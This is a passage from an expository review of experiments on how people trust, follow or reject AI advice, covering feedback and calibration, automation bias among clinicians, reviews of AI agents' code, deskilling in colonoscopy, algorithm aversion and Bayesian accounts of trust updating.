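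| 3: people were sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

People followed an assistant with a good record more than one with a bad record when they received feedback. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The third experiment is the stronger evidence because it randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback.

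These results count against the idea that people calibrate their trust just by using a machine for long enough, but the experiments were a hard test. In the first four conversations, people discussed questions they had answered confidently, and the researchers chose these so that each person had been wrong about half of them. People's own knowledge therefore gave them little help in judging the assistant. In earlier studies that Jones and colleagues discuss, people could sometimes tell good advisers from bad ones without feedback, for example when an adviser guessed an implausible date for a historical event. Four conversations are also few, people earned nothing for accuracy, and the assistant had instructions to be persuasive even when it was wrong. A user who knows the subject and checks some answers might do better.

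Feedback didn't teach people where the assistant would fail. In the final conversation of the third experiment, the assistant argued for a wrong answer to people who had been, on average, 95% confident in the correct one. Two-thirds of those who had seen the assistant be right four times gave up their correct answer. Their trust matched the assistant's record, but that record included no errors from which they could learn where it would fail.

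Trust in AI also seems to start high, so feedback mostly reduces it. The fourth experiment, in which everyone received feedback, compared an AI assistant with human advisers. When the AI first disagreed with them, people followed it 83% of the time. They followed it 90% of the time after it had given four correct answers, which was not a significant increase, but 55% of the time after a mixed record. People initially followed human advisers 50% of the time, and a better record did not significantly change this.

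Some people noticed errors without becoming more cautious. In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, people rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but by the end they followed both about equally. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when people without feedback disagreed with the assistant, it changed their minds 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. They resisted many of its false claims but were no warier of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

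### Beliefs that don't move and behaviour that doesn't follow

Even when people learn the right answer every time, they may report no change in their opinion of the machine. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who each made 30 decisions about grammar, travel plans and pictures. In each round, participants saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future.

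After feedback, the ratings moved on average about half as far as Bayes' rule implied, mostly because 67.3% of them did not move at all. Those that did move went about 95% as far as the rule implied.

Biswas and colleagues therefore distinguish three failures that an average can hide:

- A person's reported belief doesn't change after feedback.
- It changes in the right direction, but by too little.
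- It changes, but she goes on relying on the machine as before.

More evidence may do little for people who don't change their beliefs in response to it, and people who don't act on their beliefs may need help using them to make decisions.

An unchanged rating is hard to interpret. Suppose a user thinks an AI is right 70% of the time, and her belief carries as much weight as ten past cases. By Bayes' rule, one more success should raise her estimate to 8/11, or 73%, and one failure should lower it to 7/11, or 64%. If she answers in round tens, she will still report 70% after the success, even though her belief has changed. Biswas and colleagues can't separate this rounding from a refusal to learn. The 95% figure covers only the times ratings changed, so it doesn't show that anyone learns almost perfectly.

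People whose ratings of the AI never changed had probably failed to learn in some cases. Feedback had contradicted their beliefs about as much as it had everyone else's. At the end of a task, their estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by an average of 30 percentage points, compared with 21 for the others.

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people didn't always act on their beliefs about the assistant. Those who had learned that it was wrong four times out of four rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet it still persuaded them in 61% of the final conversations. When there are only two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer. Few people seem to have done this, just as many in Li and Steyvers' experiment failed to use reversed confidence.

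### Slow recovery after confident errors

People's knowledge of a machine can also go out of date. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. The researchers had invented the facts behind the questions, so nobody could look up the answers. People judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then found out whether they were correct.

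For one group, the machine's confidence was higher for right answers throughout the experiment. Another group saw ten questions like this, then five wrong answers given with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more questions like the first ten. The five errors had a lasting effect. This group bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the first group, and judged 78% of answers correctly instead of 89%. For a third group, the five answers in the middle were right but given with low confidence, which reduced bets by less than the confident errors did.

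The researchers also varied the number of confident errors the AI made. A single error had no significant effect on bets. After nine errors, people judged 72% of answers correctly up to the 40th question and 84% from then on, compared with 92% for people who had seen none. Their bets recovered less, rising only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents, while people who had seen no errors bet 6.6 and then 6.8 cents.

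Dhuliawala and colleagues treat the bets as a measure of trust in the AI, but the measure is indirect because someone certain that an answer was wrong would also have bet a lot. The low bets show more directly that people had become unsure how to read the AI's confidence. Their caution was partly reasonable, since nobody told them that the run of confident errors was over, and a confidence score of 80% now fitted both the earlier errors and many of the later right answers.

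Li and Steyvers' participants could correct for overconfidence because it stayed the same for all 50 rounds. In this experiment, the distortion ended after a few questions, and what people had learned from it then misled them. Users of real systems can face the same problem when a company updates a model and the model starts making different errors. The experiment didn't test whether an apology or explanation would have sped up the recovery.

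In a further experiment, the AI answered both trivia and maths questions but made its confident errors in only one subject. Bets fell by 0.94 cents in the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents in the other. People had partly learned where the AI failed, but they had also become more cautious about it in general. The general caution was a mistake here, because the researchers had confined the errors to one subject. With a real system, errors in maths might well be a sign that it also makes errors in trivia, and a user would have to check its answers in both subjects to find out.

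## Following a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead people to act on wrong advice despite evidence against it, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. Psychologists call the first a commission error and the second an omission error, as *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains.

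A wrong answer that matches wrong advice is not enough to show automation bias. The person might have made the same mistake alone, or might have had good reason to follow a machine that is usually right. To measure the harm from the advice, researchers need a comparison group that answered without it, and several well-known experiments lack one.

### Three routes to the same wrong answer

When an accounting program wrongly marks an invoice as paid, a bookkeeper may accept this without opening the invoice. She may open it but mistake the delivery date for the payment date because she expects to find a payment. This is anchoring, in which the first answer a person sees pulls her own judgement towards it. Or she may correctly conclude that the invoice is unpaid, then see the program's answer and decide that she must have misread the invoice.

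The books end up wrong in the same way each time, but the remedies differ. Requiring her to open every invoice would not stop her from misreading one or abandoning a correct judgement.

When people follow a machine that is wrong, the easiest failure to observe is a failure to look. In one experiment, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without an AI's prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 39%, compared with 71% when they read the same cases unaided. They also looked at these cases less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) cautions that the study was small and that its test set contained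 unusually many AI errors.

Researchers can detect when a person has abandoned her own judgement by recording her answer before she sees the advice. Anchoring is harder to identify because it happens while she is examining the evidence, and she may sincerely report that she judged for herself.

### Physicians and a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI breaking down. Of the 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced. They listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, also shown as graphs, and classified each as normal or abnormal with advice from the AI.

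The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired the sounds with graphs from different recordings, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation first. The other half had to classify the sound and rate their confidence before seeing the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This second procedure, called cognitive forcing, also let the researchers measure how well people did unaided.

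Participants' accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, when the AI was at its best, participants did worse than the AI. From the second block on they did better than it, so they were catching some of its errors, but they did worse than the cognitive-forcing group had done before seeing the advice.

In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every wrong answer agreed with the AI. Participants agreed with it on 42% of these recordings, but they would have got some of those wrong anyway.

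Few people realised that the AI had got worse. Six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned it unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

Making a judgement before seeing the advice did not help. In the last block, the group that did so scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the advice first. The two groups' scores also changed in significantly different ways over the four blocks. But a rough calculation from the spread of scores suggests that a gap this large in one block would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The result is weak evidence that judging first does harm and better evidence that it brought no large benefit here, although cognitive forcing methods such as this have reduced over-reliance in other experiments.

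This group had judged the evidence before any advice could anchor them. Their unaided accuracy did not fall significantly over the four blocks, so the decline in their final accuracy came mostly from answers they changed after seeing the advice. Their confidence in their unaided judgements fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led physicians to question themselves when they disagreed with the AI.

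That would have been reasonable on any single recording. Suppose a physician believes that she is right 75% of the time and the AI 96% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, either the AI is right and she is wrong (0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24) or she is right and the AI is wrong (0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03). The odds are eight to one in favour of the AI, so she should change her answer.

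She should have drawn a different conclusion from the number of disagreements. If both beliefs were correct, she and the AI would disagree on about 27% of recordings, but in the last block they would disagree on 75%. Her own incompetence could hardly explain this, because even by guessing at random she would agree with a good AI about half the time. But she would have to keep count to see this, and someone who considers one patient at a time has no obvious reason to do so.

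Several features of the experiment limit how far the result applies. The blocks always came in the same order, which may have contributed to the result, although simple fatigue is an unlikely explanation because unaided accuracy stayed steady. The researchers cannot separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last block from that of the mismatched graphs. Participants judged isolated sounds in a laboratory, without the other information a physician would have about a patient. Real malfunctions may also be subtler or come and go, which would probably make them harder to notice.

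### How much experience protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment that compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is, and a supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

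| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups scored almost the same. A hospital that evaluated its radiologists only on cases the AI got right therefore could not tell which of them could catch the AI's errors.

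The differences between the columns probably overstate the harm. The radiologists never rated mammograms without a suggestion, so we can't tell how many of the 12 misleading cases they would have got wrong alone, or how much the correct suggestions raised their other scores. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that nothing depended on the ratings.

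Clinicians sometimes defer less than this. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a small study whose participants, mostly nurses, trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. The paper contrasts this with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice overall, and more on correct than on incorrect advice. The dermatologists were classifying images in their own specialty, which may have made the advice easier to judge.

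### The machine or any wrong advice

Training in how AI fails might protect people who lack a specialist's experience. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients. Along with conventional resources, they could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's summary service.

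Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. The other half received a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Three assessors scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing who was in which group. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. Because the errors affected only half the cases, the loss on those cases was presumably about twice as large.

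Qazi and colleagues concluded that the errors had caused automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that one would expect the same effect from any wrong information. A physician might do just as badly after reading the same errors in a textbook or hearing them from a colleague. The trial can't settle this, because everyone was offered advice from the same chatbot.

Two more groups would help. The first would receive the same wrong recommendations, word for word, but believe that a human expert had written them. If this group did as badly, the problem would not be specific to machines. The second would receive no recommendations, which would show how much of the gap came from wrong advice doing harm and how much from right advice helping.

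In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight cases, six with correct advice and two with incorrect advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half the participants believed it came from an AI and half believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

Radiologists and the other physicians both did much worse when the advice was incorrect. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but the AI label made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. Among radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both of the cases that came with incorrect advice, as did 42% of the other physicians. Some of these cases were difficult, and the study didn't include a group that received no advice, so we can't tell how many of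 these physicians the advice misled.

This result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, but it doesn't show that the source of advice never matters. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up in which all the advice was correct, physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI. Jones and colleagues also found that people at first followed an AI assistant more readily than human advisers, though the AI's arguments may have been more persuasive.

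Even if people respond the same way to identical advice from AI and from a person, AI can mislead them more in practice. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, whereas software may show its advice first. A colleague can also say how sure she is and answer questions. The amount of advice matters too, since few physicians ask a colleague about every X-ray, but a program can comment on all of them.

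The dispute affects the choice of remedy. If people follow any plausible advice that they can't easily check, teaching them about AI's particular failings may help less than making the advice easier to check. But the trial doesn't show that the training was useless. As Sánchez notes, all 44 physicians had taken the course, so untrained physicians might have done even worse.

### Giving up "I don't know"

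Most experiments on wrong advice require an answer, but in everyday life people can often decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied whether access to AI changes how often people decline. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions each about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an Italian animation, and let them decline any question. They chose questions that the language model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

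In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could consult the model declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the rates were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied whether accuracy affected people's pay. Those with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the third experiment, the researchers reminded people of this rule before every question. In the fourth, they also displayed the AI's answer automatically. The table gives the share of questions that people declined and the share they got right.

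| Experiment and payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Every experiment included people without AI, so these results show harm more clearly than a comparison of right and wrong advice can. The AI turned some "I don't know" answers into wrong ones, but people with AI also gave fewer right answers, so some must have accepted a wrong answer to a question they would otherwise have got right. They were also more confident. In the second experiment, with no money at stake, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

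Incentives helped only a little. When money was at stake, people asked for the AI's advice less often (in the third experiment, 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3), and those with access to it answered more accurately. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. In the third experiment, people with AI and money at stake got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. At 10 cents gained or lost per answer, they would have lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

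Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the advice can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was almost always wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that, and people whose chatbots usually answer factual questions correctly might reasonably have expected the same here. The researchers found that newer models often got all but the hardest of these questions right. The experiments are stronger evidence that people don't recognise unreliable answers than that consulting an AI is foolish.

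People did better when they were paid for accuracy, even though the AI's advice was the same. If they had simply believed the AI, payment should have made little difference. The improvement suggests that some had doubts, or knowledge of their own, which they set aside when nothing was at stake. The incentives were small, and larger ones might help more.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's objection also applies here. No group received the same wrong answers from a person or a web page, so the experiments don't show whether AI suppresses "I don't know" more than other sources would. It is also unknown whether advice that is usually correct reduces "I don't know" answers as much. With such advice, declining to answer less often would often be an improvement.

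### Approving an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps instead of giving a single piece of advice. A person may set the goal, approve some steps and accept the finished work. She is then a supervisor who must check work she did not do and may not have followed.

*Looks Fine to Me*, by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), examined this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with an agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and in the other two contained a silent defect, which the check did not catch. The researchers had warned everyone that the check covered only basic functionality.

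Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them had done more than the required check on the code. They relied on that check alone in only six of the 71 cases. In 23 cases they made only general checks, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they looked into something specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. In five of those 35 cases they did not recognise what the evidence meant, and in four others they recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

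One task shows why general checks were not enough. The code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Thinking of that test requires asking what could be wrong with this particular program. These participants had checked the code, but often without asking a question that could expose the mistake.

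A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed the automatic check, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. But the second figure comes from only six people, and participants overall fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

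Ground-truth feedback may have helped more. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made extra checks equally often in both rounds but interpreted the evidence better in the second. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and one participant said the results had made him suspect a trap. The tasks were also much shorter than most real programming work, and some defects were far harder to find than others.

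Outside the laboratory, people may check less. Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom described approving an agent's commands without examining them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, discuss "approval fatigue", in which people who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Agents also produce plans, tool calls and code faster than anyone can review them, so even a person who wants to check everything might not be able to.

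Checking a machine's work less is sometimes reasonable. Several of the people interviewed said that they checked less when little was at stake, which saves time and may do little harm. The danger is that they also check less after a run of successes and don't notice when a task needs more checking.

### Whether long use erodes skill

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because extended use of AI weakens the abilities people need to supervise it. Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial operators in 1983. The argument rests on two premises: that catching a machine's errors takes skill people develop by doing the work themselves, and that they lose this skill when a machine does the work for them.

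Some evidence supports the first premise. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so familiarity with the tool did not replace knowledge of programming. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced radiologists were also the best at resisting wrong suggestions.

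The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel, growths that can become cancerous. Some clinics use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres had performed without AI. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of those performed in the three months before their centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of those performed in the three months after.

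A fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, but the study does not establish what caused it. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and Sánchez notes that the season, the mix of patients or some other trend could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that over-reliance on AI was part of the reason. Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have become less attentive without it rather than less skilled, and attention might return faster than a lost skill.

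A later trial in Norway did not find a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
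|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results before the AI was introduced, so the trial found no evidence of lost skill or lasting gain.

The Norwegian trial is a better test in some respects, because it followed the same doctors for longer and planned its comparison in advance, but it does not rule out a loss of skill. The inexperienced doctors gained practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors did no better with the AI than without it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

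The two studies also counted different things. The Norwegian measure left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, so a decline limited to small growths would not have shown up there. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, AI helped doctors find more adenomas of 5 mm or less. For experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI phase were 0.93 times the odds before it, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. In Poland the adjusted ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The intervals overlap, so both countries could have had a similar, modest decline.

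Both studies measured how well doctors worked without the AI, which matters if the system breaks down or a doctor moves to a clinic that doesn't have one. Supervising the AI requires a different skill, which is noticing what it misses while it is running. Researchers could test this by having doctors review recorded colonoscopies in which the AI overlooks known polyps. Doctors would do this before they start using the AI routinely and again a year later, and researchers would compare how many of the missed polyps they catch each time.

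## Rejecting a machine that is right

People often choose a human forecaster over a statistical formula that forecasts better. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency and showed that people who see an algorithm err lose confidence in it sooner than in a human who makes larger errors.

Some researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" only when people can see that the algorithm is the better choice, while others include any basic dislike of algorithms, according to *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*. The narrower use is safer, because someone who rejects a machine of unknown quality may just be cautious.

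### Abandoning a formula after seeing it err

In the first of five experiments by Dietvorst and his co-authors, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They used real application data to forecast each student's later success as a percentile of the class, and a statistical model made forecasts from the same data. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the results of 15 practice forecasts by the model, by themselves, by both or by neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own on ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

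People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to bet on it, even if they had seen it forecast better than they did. Seeing their own results did not make people less likely to bet on themselves. The table shows people's average confidence in each forecaster, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Results people had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
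| Their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Participants who had seen the model perform were about as confident in it as in themselves, yet most of them bet on their own forecasts. The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, while participants' own forecasts earned $1.38.

The pattern held when people had to choose between the model and another participant. It also held when the task changed to ranking US states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better.

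The admissions model was still inaccurate in absolute terms. Its practice forecasts were off by 23 percentiles on average, only slightly better than the error of about 25 from placing every student at the 50th percentile. People's own forecasts were off by 27. Participants who had hoped for a more accurate model would be disappointed, but their pay depended on whether they could do better themselves.

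### Preferring the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then let them revise their guesses after receiving advice. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was off by one pound. People moved 45% of the way towards it when told it came from an algorithm, and 30% when told it came from participants in an earlier study. Forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction gave similar results. Other researchers, asked to predict the outcome of one of these experiments, expected people to prefer the human advice.

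People showed appreciation in this sense, but they still underused the advice under both labels. The advice was the average of 415 people's guesses, which is usually much better than one person's guess, so they should have moved their own guesses most of the way towards it.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. The people guessing weights received one piece of advice and never saw the algorithm err. Logg and colleagues point out that in the earlier experiments, people who hadn't seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose the human.

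Whether people reject an algorithm also depends on the alternative. People tend to overrate their own judgement, so preferring their own answer to an algorithm's may reflect overconfidence more than distrust of machines. In one of the 2019 experiments, participants' preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate instead of another person's. Comparisons with other people are also hard to interpret, because "a human" may be a doctor in one experiment and a random stranger in another. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites evidence that the way researchers describe the two advisers changes how competent each one seems, which could lead people to prefer either one. This may partly explain why people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues at first trusted a chatbot more than human advisers.

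Whether people reject AI also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they considered it more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. When either condition failed, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. This fits the earlier results, because a visible error can make an algorithm seem less capable, and people have preferred friends' recommendations of books and jokes to a computer's.

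An average over all tasks is therefore not very informative. A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 comparisons from consumer research and finds a mild average aversion of 0.21 standard deviations. But its prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, runs from an aversion of 1.20 to a preference of 0.78.

The type of error may matter as well. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) proposes that people react differently to a mistake many humans would make than to one almost nobody would make. Participants in the forecasting experiments thought the model was better than they were at avoiding obvious mistakes, so an obvious mistake by a machine would be especially surprising and would damage trust more than a near miss on a hard case.

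### What one error should change

A machine that is right 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, so an occasional error is just what its record predicts. How far an error should lower someone's estimate depends on how much evidence the estimate rests on. If she expects the machine to be right with probability *p*, and this belief carries as much weight as *n* past cases, then after one error

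new estimate = *np*/(*n* + 1)

Suppose a user has watched a machine get 90 out of 100 cases right. One more error lowers her estimate of its accuracy from 90% to 89%. If her 90% is instead a guess that she gives only as much weight as two past cases, the same error lowers it to 60%. A sharp drop is reasonable when she had little evidence for her confidence.

This applies to some of the people who abandoned the model. In the larger airline experiment, those who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15, so losing confidence brought them closer to the true figure of 6.

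People may also start with the wrong idea of how machines fail. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes a "perfect automation schema", in which users expect a machine to be flawless and take any error as a sign that it is fundamentally inadequate, though they readily blame a person's error on circumstances. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a machine is never wrong, and thinks that if it does make errors, it is right 60% of the time. She therefore expects it to be right in 96% of cases. A single error rules out perfection, so her estimate drops to 60%, which follows correctly from her mistaken starting assumption.

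A sharp drop in trust is also justified when an error points to a cause that will produce more errors. For example, a sat-nav might find the fastest route 95% of the time with a current map and 50% with an outdated one. The driver thinks there is a 2% chance that the map is outdated, so she expects the sat-nav to be right about 94% of the time.

- If she learns only that one route was wrong, the probability of an outdated map rises to 0.02 × 0.5/(0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05), or 17%. She should now expect it to be right 87% of the time.
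- If it sends her to a bridge that no longer exists, she has learned more. Suppose this happens on one trip in four with an outdated map and one in 1,000 with a current map. The probability of an outdated map rises to 84%, and her estimate should fall to 57%.

People have some reason to react more strongly to a machine's errors than to a person's. A tired person may get a case wrong and then get the same case right the next day. A machine's error is more likely to recur, because the machine usually applies the same procedure to similar cases. But the error is a reason for distrust only in cases that share its cause, and people often generalise further. In the experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, confident errors in one subject also made people warier of the AI's answers in another.

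The Bayesian argument doesn't justify the choices people made in the forecasting experiments, because losing trust in one forecaster is a reason to switch only if the other now looks better. People who saw both sets of results saw themselves make larger errors than the machine on the same cases, so they usually had at least as much reason to doubt themselves.

### Radiologists who gain nothing from a better AI

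People can waste good advice without rejecting it outright. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various findings on chest X-rays. The radiologists worked with or without an AI's estimates, and with or without the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not use. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists.

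The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved closer to the AI's but became no more accurate on average. The predictions improved their accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

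To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists combine the AI's prediction with their own judgement:

log-odds(final estimate) = 0.26 × log(evidence ratio) + 0.88 × log-odds(own estimate)

The evidence ratio is how many times more probable the AI's prediction is for a patient with the condition than for one without it. An ideal reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, she would also calculate the ratio for patients whose X-rays look like this one to her. The radiologists differed from this ideal in two ways.

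The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of a condition at 20%, and the AI has noticed something she missed that should multiply her odds by 5. Her odds should rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of 56%. With the weights estimated for the radiologists, she reaches only 31%. The radiologists' choices implied that a missed condition was typically twice as bad as a needless follow-up, so follow-up is worthwhile when the probability is above one in three. At 31%, she would wrongly send the patient home.

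They also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have the condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and estimates a 40% chance of disease, and the AI then reports 30%. Among patients in general, a prediction of 30% is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. But the AI's prediction already reflects the same shadow, and it is usually higher when such a shadow is disease. For this patient, 30% is evidence against the condition, and the correct estimate might be 25%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence raises the estimate to 50%.

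In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight can't do harm by itself, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Ignoring the overlap can move her in the wrong direction, which makes it risky to persuade her to trust the AI more. If the radiologist in the second example gave the AI full weight and still ignored the overlap, her estimate would get worse, rising to 72%.

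The data fit this account. In a quarter of assessments, the model predicted that radiologists would move in the right direction without overshooting, and their error fell by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 22.5%, it predicted a move in the wrong direction, and the error rose by 0.042. In the rest, it predicted a move in the right direction that might overshoot, and the error rose by 0.032. The average change across all assessments was close to zero.

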